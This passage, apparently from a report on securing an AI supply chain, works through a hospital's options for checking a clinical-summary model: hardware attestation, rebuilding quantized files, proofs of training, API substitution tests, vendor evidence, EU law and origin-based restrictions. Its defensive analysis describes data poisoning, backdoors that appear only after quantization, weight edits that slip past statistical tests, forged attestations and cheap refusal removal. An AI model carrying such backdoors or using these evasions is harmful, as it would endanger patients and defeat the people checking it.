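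How much the hospital gains from B's attestation therefore depends on whom it suspects. If B trains on its own servers, B could extract a key and sign a quote that lists clean letters and the approved program next to the hash of a poisoned model. The attestation therefore gives the hospital little more protection against a dishonest B than B's signature would, though it still helps against a remote intruder or a staff member without physical access to the machines. C, who works at home, could also forge a quote.

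Renting a server from a large cloud company helps, because B's staff never touch it, but the hospital has to check that B did rent one. B could buy a single server, extract its key and use it to sign quotes about runs that supposedly took place in the cloud. Some services have responded to TEE.fail by demanding evidence that a machine is in a known data centre, or by accepting only particular processors from a list. These precautions are sensible, but they require trusting the cloud company again, which TEEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

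### A genuine attestation of a poisoned run

Now suppose that nobody forges anything. B rents a protected server from a reputable cloud company and uses a training program that outside experts have read. But a clerk at B has slipped altered letters into the collection, with example summaries that leave out the allergies of patients on a certain drug. The chip measures the program, and the measurement matches the reference value. The program hashes the letters, trains on them as specified and hashes the new weights, and the chip signs the quote. The hospital's verifier is right to accept the quote, because every value in it is correct, but the model still leaves those patients' allergies out of its summaries.

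Duddu and colleagues write that attestation guarantees which computations took place, "not their correctness". An approved program that contains a flaw would still pass, because the measurement shows only that this program ran.

The attestation does rule out some other explanations. Once somebody finds the altered letters, B can't claim to have trained on a different collection, and investigators can rule out an intruder changing the weights before the run ended. Attested training could also block the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues hid in a classifier's random numbers. If the measured program draws its random numbers inside the TEE, as in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, the trainer can't tamper with them.

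The hospital could go further and have a TEE inspect the letters. Laminator, for instance, can attest to the proportion of women in a dataset without revealing any of the records, and Duddu and colleagues say it can attest to any property that someone can express in Python. The hospital could write a program that finds the allergies in each letter and checks that the example summary mentions them. B would run the program in a TEE and return the result with a quote, and the hospital would check that the quote contained the same H(letters) as the one from the training run. As long as the program recognised the allergies, this would expose the clerk's letters without the hospital reading any of them. The program would not catch the letters if the clerk had used them to teach the model to halve a dose instead.

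## Checking a claim by repeating or proving the computation

Trusting an attestation from B's server means trusting that the chip's key has stayed secret and that nobody with physical access has tampered with the machine. Re-derivation avoids both dependencies by repeating a production step from its stated inputs and checking that the same bytes come out. If C claims to have compressed B's model with a certain program and settings, anyone who has B's model can run that program with those settings, hash the result and compare it with the hash of C's file. If the hashes match, the claim is true, whether or not C is honest or careful.

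The person who repeats the step still has to trust their own computer and the compression program, but programmers can read that program. A hospital without the time to repeat the step could rely on others. Liu and Tsai propose that independent rebuilders repeat the compression and publish signed results in an append-only log. One honest rebuilder is then enough to expose a false claim, and anyone who doubts a reported mismatch can repeat the work.

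### Reproducible builds

The idea of checking a computation by repeating it comes from ordinary software. Most people install a compiled program rather than compiling the source code themselves, so an attacker who controls the build machine can add code that no reader of the source would find. Developers in the reproducible-builds movement make source code compile to the same bytes on anyone's machine, so outsiders can rebuild a program and compare the result with the distributed copy.

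After a decade of this work, more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, come out identical when testers build them twice under deliberately different conditions. Many of the remaining differences are incidental, such as timestamps and folder names, and developers can standardise them. For anything else that affects the output, they record the build environment so that others can recreate it.

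### Why honest runs give different weights

Models are harder to reproduce because the differences are in the weights themselves. Computers usually do a model's arithmetic with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so nearly every operation rounds its result. Suppose a computer that keeps three digits adds 1,000 + 4 + 4. Working from the left, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds the second 4 and gets 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010.

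A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes and combines the parts in an order that depends on the hardware. Two types of GPU can therefore compute slightly different sums from the same numbers. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so the weights from two runs diverge even when both runs were performed honestly.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism, getting the same result every time on one machine, from bitwise reproducibility, getting it on different hardware too. The "deterministic mode" in most machine-learning software provides only the first. Besides rounding order, several other differences between platforms can change the result. Some processors calculate a × b + c in a single instruction that rounds once, while others round twice. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. Random number generators on different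 platforms also produce different sequences from the same seed.

### Re-deriving compressed models

Compression ought to be the easiest step to repeat, since the usual program for GGUF files, llama.cpp, does it on an ordinary processor. In October 2026 Liu and Tsai reported how often an outsider could do so. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, dropped two that had no GGUF weights, and checked the other 198 for four things:

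- the full-precision weights that the publisher compressed;
- the version of the compression program;
- the importance matrix, if the publisher used one (statistics, collected by running the model on sample text, that guide the rounding);
- the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and floating-point settings.

None of the 198 recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the computation. For 148 of them, an outsider could in principle obtain the weights and any importance matrix. But GGUF has no field for the build environment, so a score of zero was inevitable for that part of the test, and no publisher described the environment on the model's page. Nineteen did name the llama.cpp release they had used.

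The team then tried to re-derive eight files from four repositories by one publisher, who had shared the full-precision weights, the importance matrix and the release number. With only this information and the standard settings, one file matched. Two undisclosed settings accounted for most of the failures. The first was the recipe, which sets the number format for each part of the model. The publisher had given only the name of a standard recipe, "Q4_K_M", but had departed from it in some of the models. The second was whether the compiler used floating-point contraction, which merges a multiplication and an addition into one instruction.

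With both settings supplied, seven of the eight files matched exactly on x86 processors, and five did on Arm. The file that failed to match on x86 came from an older llama.cpp release whose output also depends on the instruction set of the machine that built the program. None of the six configurations tested reproduced it.

This publisher's pages were unusually informative, so we can't use its figure of seven out of eight to estimate the rate for other repositories. The figure of zero out of 198 is too pessimistic, because the compressed file's header contains the recipe and a patient outsider can try both contraction settings. Some of these files can therefore already be checked by trial and error.

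The importance matrix is harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same sample text, and none of its 186 entries matched the publisher's exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but compressing with the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. A publisher therefore has to supply the matrix itself.

The contraction problem is easy to fix. In one test, turning contraction off made each of the four compression formats give identical results on both kinds of processor, with no measurable loss of quality. As of September 2026, llama.cpp still didn't turn contraction off by default.

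Accepting a near match would let an attacker hide changes to the model, although it would be simpler. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, an attacker could make about two million small edits without exceeding the differences between honest builds. Even a few carefully chosen edits can do damage. Liu and Tsai slightly changed the numbers for a single token, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". All three of their statistical tests missed the change, but comparing hashes would have caught it.

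### Linking C's file to the signed original

A's and B's signatures don't cover C's file, because compression changed the bytes, but the hospital could use re-derivation to check that the file came from B's weights. It would verify B's signature, compress B's weights as C claims to have done, and compare the hash of the result with the hash of C's file.

However, once the hospital had done that, it would have its own compressed copy and wouldn't need C's. Re-derivation makes more sense when a few people do the work and publish the result for the thousands who download C's file. Re-derivation also leaves the step from A to B unchecked, because repeating the fine-tuning would require B's clinical letters.

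An exact match also doesn't show that the inputs were safe. If A's model has a backdoor that survives compression, every honest rebuilder will reproduce it. Liu and Tsai cite a worse attack, published by Egashira and others in 2025, in which the attacker prepares a full-precision model that misbehaves only after somebody quantizes it. Liu and Tsai made a preliminary attempt to recreate this attack on a small model, but it failed. With such a model, C could activate the bad behaviour just by compressing it honestly. The hospital should therefore run its safety tests on the compressed file it will use, even if B has already tested the original.

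### Repeating a training run

Repeating A's pretraining is much harder. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) gives two reasons why a verifier can't simply rerun it: the developer wouldn't want to reveal its data and weights, and the check would take as much computing as the original run. Instead, the developer usually keeps a training transcript (the settings, the data in order and intermediate snapshots of the weights) so that a verifier can check parts of it.

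*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls such a scheme a proof of training data. The developer saves a checkpoint after each segment of training and gives the whole transcript to the verifier, who then makes three kinds of check.

The first concerns the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the data. The developer must compute it as

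seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r),

where H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents and r is a short number of the developer's choice. Changing one document changes the seed completely. A developer who has secretly trained on forbidden data therefore can't easily construct an innocent dataset that leads to the same weights.

The second check uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For a document d and checkpoint W, the verifier calculates

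M(d, W) = (average loss on unseen text) − (loss on d),

where loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. M should jump at the checkpoint right after the segment that contains d. If it doesn't, the developer may have skipped the data or invented the checkpoint. The third check is to retrain suspicious segments, allowing for small hardware differences.

The seed and memory checks take about 1.3% as much computation as the training when the verifier samples 1% of the data. Retraining adds to that. In tests on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the checks exposed invented checkpoints and skipped data. But a verifier can't test whether a model remembers a document that the verifier doesn't know about. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small secret additions to the data and so can't find an inserted backdoor.

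Later systems rely more on exact repetition. In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a client pays at least two companies to run the same job. If their results differ, a referee compares the hashes of their checkpoints to find where they first disagree. The companies rerun that stretch with more frequent checkpoints until the dispute is narrowed to one step, and then to one operation. The referee carries out that operation and rejects whichever company got it wrong.

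The client gets the right result as long as at least one company is honest. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the companies repeat less than 6% of the job to settle a dispute. But the client pays for at least two full runs, and reproducible arithmetic slowed the training of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by around 60%. B could perhaps afford this for fine-tuning, but A is unlikely to pay for its pretraining twice.

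In September 2026, Gensyn released Open-1B, the 1.6-billion-parameter model that Donaghy and colleagues describe. Gensyn published the pretraining data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 training steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and check whether the hash matches. This would reveal a step in which the trainer had used undisclosed data, but it would not reveal poison in the published data.

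Training took 48 GPUs about four weeks and ran at roughly a fifth of the speed of standard software. With that slowdown, a run that normally takes three months would take more than a year. The published speeds imply about 86,000 steps, and one of those GPUs would need around 15 minutes to replay each step. Checking the whole run on a single GPU would take nearly two and a half years, so the plan is for many volunteers to check a few steps each.

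*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a check that runs on the developer's own machines. A program runs alongside training and keeps a signed log. For each step, it records a hash of the data and short fingerprints of the weights before and after. It also repeats a random 1% of the steps and compares the results. Outsiders can then check the log without seeing the private data.

Training a 2-billion-parameter model this way took at most 19% longer, by far the most practical of these overheads. But the logging program is vulnerable because it runs on a machine the developer controls. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that the developer can't forge its behaviour or extract its contents, though a determined developer has a strong incentive to try. Running the program in a TEE would better protect it from anyone without physical access to the machine.

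### How many segments to check

Random checks catch widespread cheating easily but are poor at catching rare cheating. Suppose a training run has N segments, the developer altered m of them, and a verifier repeats k segments chosen at random. The chance of picking at least one altered segment is

P = 1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ.

If 10 of 10,000 segments are altered, each random check has a 99.9% chance of missing them. After 3,000 checks, the verifier has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of having found at least one. If the verifier never checks the same segment twice, about 2,600 checks are enough, but that is still more than a quarter of the training. For a run that cost $100 million, the checks would cost about $26 million.

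If the developer altered 1,000 of 10,000 segments, the verifier would have to repeat about 29, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If the developer altered only one segment, the verifier would have to repeat 9,500 for the same chance. The developer must also commit to the whole transcript before the verifier chooses which segments to repeat, for instance by publishing a hash of every checkpoint. Otherwise the developer could prepare honest versions of just the segments it had to show.

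Backdoors may well fall into the hard case. A single step of Open-1B's training used 1,152 passages of 4,096 tokens each, so the 250 poisoned documents from the gibberish experiment would fit in one step. A system that repeats 1% of steps would have a 1% chance of checking that step. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection at the poisoning rates they considered dangerous, but they spread the altered data evenly over the run. The gibberish experiment also scattered its documents, so it doesn't show whether a backdoor would take hold if the attacker put them all in one step.

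### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince others that a computation gave a certain result without revealing private inputs and without anyone repeating the computation. In a common design, the prover translates the computation into equations and encodes all the intermediate numbers as polynomials. The prover commits to these polynomials, much as publishing a hash commits someone to a file, and then answers questions about their values at random points. Two different polynomials agree at very few points, so a prover who cheated would almost certainly give at least one wrong answer.

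Such a proof is quick to check, but according to Arun and colleagues, producing it takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. The table shows figures for Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT and the two earlier systems they compare it with, Kaizen and ZKAudit, along with results from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025).

| What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce the proof |
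|---|---|---|
| One training step (ZKAudit) | Image model, 3.5 million parameters | 328 seconds |
| One training step (Kaizen) | Image model, 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds |
| One step of fine-tuning a small add-on (*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*) | Language model | 17 to 31 seconds |
| One test score (zkLLMPoT) | Language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds |
| One test score (zkLLMPoT) | Language model, 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |

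At Kaizen's speed, proving 86,000 training steps would take about 2.4 years, even for a model 160 times smaller than Open-1B. Fine-tuning looks more feasible. LoRA, a fine-tuning method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones, so there is less to prove. At 17 seconds a step, B could prove 10,000 steps in about two days, and the hospital could check the combined proof in a fraction of a second. The proof would show that B's model was trained on a particular set of letters, but it would still be valid if a clerk had poisoned them.

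*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) links a model's answer to a dataset without proving the training steps. An authority, such as a hospital, signs a description of the dataset, and the proof keeps both the data and the weights secret. The paper reports producing proofs in under a second and describes the result as a statistical guarantee that the model encountered the claimed data. That is much weaker than proof of how the model was trained, and it's hard to see how a method that skips the training could rule out 250 extra documents.

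Liang and colleagues also leave out training and prove only the finished model's test score. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor picks the test passages, which prevents the developer from tuning the model to them. The developer then proves the score. The reported proving times add up separately measured operations for a 512-token input, and committing to the weights takes about two more minutes per billion parameters. An API customer could use this method to confirm a score on its own notes without seeing the weights. A backdoored model would also score well unless the notes contained the trigger. Hardware attestation can support similar claims with far less computation if the customer trusts the chip.

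### Testing which model answers an API

An API provider could save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model while charging for the advertised one. Without a proof or an attestation, a customer can still look for statistical signs that the provider is using a different model. If the advertised model is open-weight, an auditor can run a trusted copy and compare its outputs with the API's.

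*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tests whether the model behind an API behaves identically to a trusted copy. It uses prompts that resemble ordinary traffic, because a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test prompts and send them to the genuine model. Substituting another model only some of the time also helps a provider avoid detection. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that an earlier test, which compares samples of text from the API and the trusted copy, did no better than chance when the provider replaced 20% of the answers. That test was also poor at telling smaller models from their quantized versions.

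Honest providers complicate matters because they choose different settings, such as how randomly the model picks words, and often don't document them. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate these differences from substitution. Their test scores each answer by how much it would surprise the advertised model:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

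An unusual setting shifts the scores of all the answers together, so the test first adjusts for the average shift. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the provider if there are more than an honest provider's settings would produce. The limit was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200, depending on the model and the type of request.

The team tried this on 26 ordinary services that they classed as honest, and the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. They also simulated providers that replaced 10% of answers. With 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on a GPU. The team's adaptations of two older tests, including the rank-based one, detected nothing when those tests had to allow for the same range of honest settings.

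But the test failed in ways that matter for the hospital. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform, the test detected it at most 7% of the time on long answers, even when a quarter of the answers came from the substitute. The test also flagged one provider in 79% to 99% of audits because the provider added its own standing instructions to every request. Services that ran heavily compressed copies usually passed when the answers were short.

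A backdoored copy of the advertised model would be even harder to detect, since it could answer almost every request exactly as the genuine model would. The test also requires the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a model the developer keeps private.

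## What a vendor's own evidence is worth

Vendor evidence is what a supplier says or provides about its own model, including audits it commissions. An API customer using a private model has to rely largely on what the provider chooses to share. The hospital depends on A and B in the same way for anything that C's file doesn't reveal. A vendor has an interest in looking good, but its evidence can still be worth something if someone else could disprove any false claims in it.

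| Evidence | What somebody examined | Who could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statement, such as "we take security seriously" | Nothing | Nobody, because it is too vague |
| System card that explains its methods | The model's behaviour in the vendor's own tests | Anyone who can repeat the tests on the same model |
| Certificate against a standard | The organisation's procedures | The certifying auditor |
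| Audit by an outsider whom the vendor pays | Whatever the vendor hired the auditor to examine | The auditor, if the vendor allows publication |
| Access for independent testers | Whatever the testers choose, as far as their access goes | Any of the testers |

Evidence lower in the table is usually stronger, though a detailed system card can be worth more than a narrow audit.

### System cards

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing how it tested the model's abilities and risks and what it found. The hospital can't check a general claim from B that its summaries are safe. If B writes that the model left out an allergy in 3 of 2,000 invented test letters, and publishes the letters and the scoring program, the hospital can repeat the test. It should run the test on C's compressed file, because B never tested that file.

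Few system cards allow this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 large developers on whether they disclose 100 items of information. The developers reported many tests but often said too little about their methods for outsiders to reproduce the results. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, and a model trained on the questions will score too well. Even a card with reproducible results covers only the prompts the developer tried, so A could publish an accurate card for a model with a backdoor.

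### Certificates

A certificate covers an organisation's processes, not its model's weights. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. An auditor checks that the organisation has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, manages its suppliers and corrects its mistakes. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year. The hospital should check that the certificate's stated scope includes the team that made its model.

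SOC 2 is an accountant's report rather than a certificate. An accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Security is the only required topic. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. For a Type 2 report on B, the accountants might pick 25 former employees and check whether B closed their accounts on time.

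Checks like these make it harder for an intruder to steal a password and replace B's weights, which is one of the likelier attacks. They provide almost no evidence about what the weights do. The hospital should ask for the full SOC 2 report because it lists the controls that failed and any suppliers the accountants did not examine. Vendors usually share the full report only under a confidentiality agreement.

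### Auditors and independent testers

An outside auditor can examine the model, but the vendor who pays usually decides which version the auditor sees, for how long, and what becomes public. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, summarises an example alongside its article *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The evaluation organisation METR estimated how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, and said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic may have had good commercial reasons for the redactions, but readers can't check the estimate against the redacted evidence.

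Independent testers choose their own questions, but they still need the vendor's cooperation to test a private model. Several of the items that Wan and colleagues look for cover this cooperation: free credits for researchers, special access, and a "safe harbor", meaning a stated policy on legal action against people who test in good faith. Testers don't need such permission for an open-weight model. Anyone can download A's model and publish unfavorable results. Nobody outside B can test B's training data that way, though. The hospital also shouldn't assume that somebody has tested a model just because anyone could.

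### A vendor deceived by its own contractor

Suppose B is honest and hires a contractor, D, to write example summaries for 100,000 clinical letters. D promises to use nurses but passes some of the work to a cheaper freelancer without telling B. In 250 of the examples, the freelancer deliberately leaves out the allergies of patients on a certain drug. B trains on the examples and tells the hospital that nurses wrote them all, which B believes.

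B's system card may make matters worse. If B set aside some of D's examples as a test, the "correct" answers for patients on that drug may leave out the allergies too, and a model that repeats the omission will score well. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's supply-chain guidance warns that a comparison is invalid if the reference data is also poisoned.

An ISO auditor could confirm that B has a procedure for vetting suppliers and that B followed it with D. A SOC 2 report may exclude D, since the rules let a company leave its subcontractors out of the examination. An outsider who tested the model on fresh notes might find the omission, but only if some of the notes mentioned the drug and the tester compared each summary with its note.

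B itself could have caught the freelancer by paying someone unconnected with D to compare a random sample of summaries with the letters. A reviewer who reads only the summaries will find nothing wrong, because they are fluent and plausible. With 250 bad examples in 100,000, a sample of 200 has a 39% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 1,000 has a 92% chance. Sampling works far better here than in A's web data because the collection is so much smaller. This backdoor may well need more than 250 examples, in which case the chances are higher.

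### Questions for the hospital to ask

The joint Australian guidance lists a key question for each of ten risks and advises buyers to use these questions when dealing with vendors. The March 2026 update added advice on quarantining and testing outside data and on testing whether models behave as expected, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's summary of changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). The guidance suggests protective measures but doesn't grade vendors' answers. It would help the hospital to separate answers that describe an intention from those that somebody could check.

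| Question, in short | Weak answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the training data come from? | "Trusted clinical sources" | Named sources, dataset hashes, and who wrote the example summaries |
| How do you know nobody tampered with the data? | "We filter our data" | An outside reviewer compared 1,000 random summaries with their letters, and B shares the results |
| How do you verify a saved model? | "We scan every file" | A signed release in a format that can't hold code |
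| How do you know nobody modified the model? | "Access is restricted" | Logged changes, and hashes from the end of training that match the release |
| How do you avoid risk from other companies' poor security? | "We vet all our suppliers" | A list of contractors, their duty to report incidents, and B's own checks on their work |

The remaining questions cover leaks of training data, malware hidden in weights, resistance to unusual inputs, other software, and hardware. If the vendor doesn't know an answer, saying so is more useful than a vague assurance, because the hospital can then decide what else it needs.

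Fine-tuning and compression deserve less weight as safeguards than a vendor might give them. The agencies say in their guidance that they can reduce some poisoning and hidden malware, and C's file has been through both. But some laboratory backdoors have survived further training, and others appear only after compression. B would have taken both steps anyway, so pointing to them shouldn't be enough to satisfy the hospital.

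### How much developers disclose

Most large developers would struggle to answer even the first question publicly. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index (Wan et al., 2025), the latest edition, gives developers an average score of 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The scores before and after the drop aren't directly comparable, because the team rewrote the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. But Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, and some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, had disclosed its training compute in 2024 but no longer did.

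The index covers the supply chain mostly under "upstream", a group of 34 indicators. Twenty of them concern data, including the five largest sources of public data, the instructions given to people who write examples, and whether any outsider has direct access to the data. Training data was among the most opaque topics in the index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their training data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that the four companies selling mainly to businesses earned about five times as many upstream points, on average, as the other nine. This is probably partly because business customers ask for this information, so the hospital has some grounds for asking too.

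Developers that publish a model's weights aren't always open about how they made them. Among open-weight developers, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 on the index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. The index measures disclosure rather than security, and it doesn't cover small firms like B or volunteers like C.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, a category that covers most foundation models, to disclose some information. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

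| Document | Main contents | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Design, training process, origins and filtering of the data, test results | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Abilities, limits, how to integrate it, type and origins of the data | Those companies |
| Summary of training content | Main datasets and the most heavily used web domains | Everyone |

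(Providers also need a copyright policy, which has little to do with security.)

The technical documentation is potentially the best vendor evidence, because the authorities who read it can demand more information and test the model. But the hospital can't get it from them, because they have to protect trade secrets. A hospital that builds its own summarising system would probably qualify for the second document. However, the Act exempts models under a free and open-source licence from the first two duties if their weights and certain other information are public, unless they pose "systemic risk".

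The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations. Training takes about six calculations per weight per token, so a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6.3 × 10^24. If A's model is of that kind, A probably owes the hospital nothing beyond the public summary. Under the Commission's template, the summary lists the top 10% of web domains by the amount of text collected, so a small site where an attacker planted a few documents would probably not appear.

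B and C probably owe nothing under these rules. According to the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing that the original did. B's fine-tuning would fall far short. Cursor said that three-quarters of the computing behind Composer 2 was its own, three times as much as the base model used, which would put it over that threshold. The template also calls for the names of any models the provider modified, so a summary for Composer 2 should have mentioned Kimi.

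### Country of origin

A buyer with little evidence about a model may judge it by where it comes from. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China argued for this in their November 2026 report on Chinese open-weight models. They had spent seven months collecting documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, and had also received classified briefings.

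The evidence that American companies use Chinese models is strong. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models on a significant scale. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures would not have shown this use.

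The evidence of danger is more mixed, and much of it doesn't concern hidden behaviour. The committees draw on NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which accuses six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models to train their own. This extraction harms the American developers, but it isn't evidence that the resulting models harm their users. According to Bot Mutiny, the committees also report that someone could spend an estimated $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of a model made by the Chinese company Zhipu from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. Users can also strip the safeguards from other countries' open-weight models, and the danger is mainly to the people those users then attack.

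Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. This closely resembles a backdoor, because certain words in a prompt make the output worse. Somebody may have intended it, or it may be a side effect of training the models to avoid those topics. For a buyer like the hospital, the insecure code is a problem either way. The researchers discovered it by testing the models, though, which is an argument for judging the model itself.

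The committees' 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, a standard for model provenance, an AI bill of materials and systematic evaluation of Chinese models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow process for waivers. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* also reports a proposed ban on using federal cybersecurity grants to buy these models. An existing order already keeps DeepSeek out of federal civilian systems. Cursor told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, Mint reports.

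*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) calls the section on security risks "a bit handwavy". The committees warn that ordinary tests may miss problems in Chinese models. Uren replies that this is presumably true of any AI system, so organisations should take precautions wherever a model comes from. Uren is right about the tests. Poisoned web pages can end up in an American developer's data as easily as in a Chinese developer's, and the freelancer who corrupted B's letters could live anywhere.

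A model's nationality can also be hard to define. Composer 2 has Chinese ancestry and mostly American training. If the three agencies are right, several Chinese models learned partly from American ones. The committees also cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms sell Chinese laboratories about $500 million of training data a year. Wan and colleagues found that American companies scored only slightly higher than others on disclosure, mostly for information about how people use their models rather than how the companies built them.

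But a buyer can't ignore the developer and judge only the file, because tests of the file are too weak. Suppose the hospital thinks that 1 in 1,000 models from most developers has a backdoor, but 1 in 200 from developers whom a hostile government could order to plant one. (Both figures are invented.) If a scanner detects 10% of such backdoors and never flags a clean model, the risk that a model has a backdoor after passing the scan is about 1 in 1,100 for the first group and 1 in 220 for the second, which is still about five times as high. A better scanner would lower both risks but leave the ratio between them about the same.

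A model's country of origin is therefore a reasonable guide to how much other evidence to demand, especially if the buyer has reason to fear a particular government. It is a poor substitute for that evidence, because an American model can still be compromised through stolen passwords or dishonest contractors. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that widespread use of Chinese models creates dependence, which gives Beijing leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Inspecting a model's files cannot settle that argument, which is about national policy.

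Any restriction by origin also depends on provenance records, which are often missing. If C renamed a Chinese model, the hospital would break the rule without knowing it. In Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution warns that an outright ban on freely available models could conflict with the US constitution's protection of speech. Chan and another analyst, Daniel Remler, prefer setting rules for government suppliers and publishing security findings. Published findings would help a hospital in any country.

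### Contract terms that give evidence force

The hospital could write B's main claims into the contract as warranties, for example that nurses wrote all the example summaries. B would then normally be liable if a claim turned out to be false, even if B had believed it. This gives B a financial reason to check D's work, which it might otherwise have taken on trust.

Version pinning means the vendor keeps supplying one exact version until an agreed date. If the hospital downloads the model, it can pin the version itself by recording the file's hash. An API customer needs the provider's promise, and preferably a hardware attestation of the weights' hash, because outside tests would probably miss a small change. The Australian guidance recommends a registry of the specific versions an organisation has tested and approved.

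A notice clause requires the vendor to announce changes in advance, say 30 days, so that the hospital can repeat its tests. The clause should cover changes to the weights, the compression and the provider's standing instructions to the model, any of which can alter a summary. It should also cover the use of a new contractor for training data.

The most important part of an incident-reporting clause is its definition of an incident, which should cover any discovery that casts doubt on the training data, the weights or a statement B has made. Contracts often require a supplier to report a data breach, but if B discovers that a freelancer altered 250 letters, no data has been stolen and B might not think it has to tell anyone. The Australian guidance says that direct and third-party suppliers should report incidents when they discover them, so B needs a matching clause in its contract with D.

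Audit rights let the hospital examine B's records, either itself or through an auditor it chooses, who answers to the hospital rather than the vendor. The right is worth little if B has deleted the letters or D can refuse to cooperate. The contract should therefore require B to keep the data and logs for as long as the hospital uses the model, and to obtain the same right over D. Patient confidentiality will limit what an auditor can see, but an auditor bound by secrecy could still compare a sample of summaries with the corresponding letters.

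The hospital can't get any of this from C, who is a volunteer, and probably can't get it from A either, because open licences usually provide a model "as is" with no warranty. The simplest way to avoid relying on C is to have B supply a compressed file under contract. Even then, the contract helps only after somebody notices a problem, and a small company like B may be unable to pay for the harm.

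The hospital also needs to be able to replace the model quickly. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, although it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. If the hospital learned of a backdoor in a model that took six months to replace, it would have to go without summaries in the meantime or keep using a model it knew was unsafe.

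### Limits on the deployed model

If the hospital can't get good evidence, it can reduce the damage a bad model could do. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert whom Smalley quotes, expects companies to ignore security to save money, but DoorDash at least described sensible precautions. According to Uren, the company checks model files against hashes, allows only secure formats, and treats the model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted.

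For the hospital, this means the model receives one note at a time and returns text. It has no internet connection, no access to other patients' files and no permission to change a record or order a drug. These limits leave very few ways for a backdoor to leak data or spread, but the summaries could still leave out allergies.

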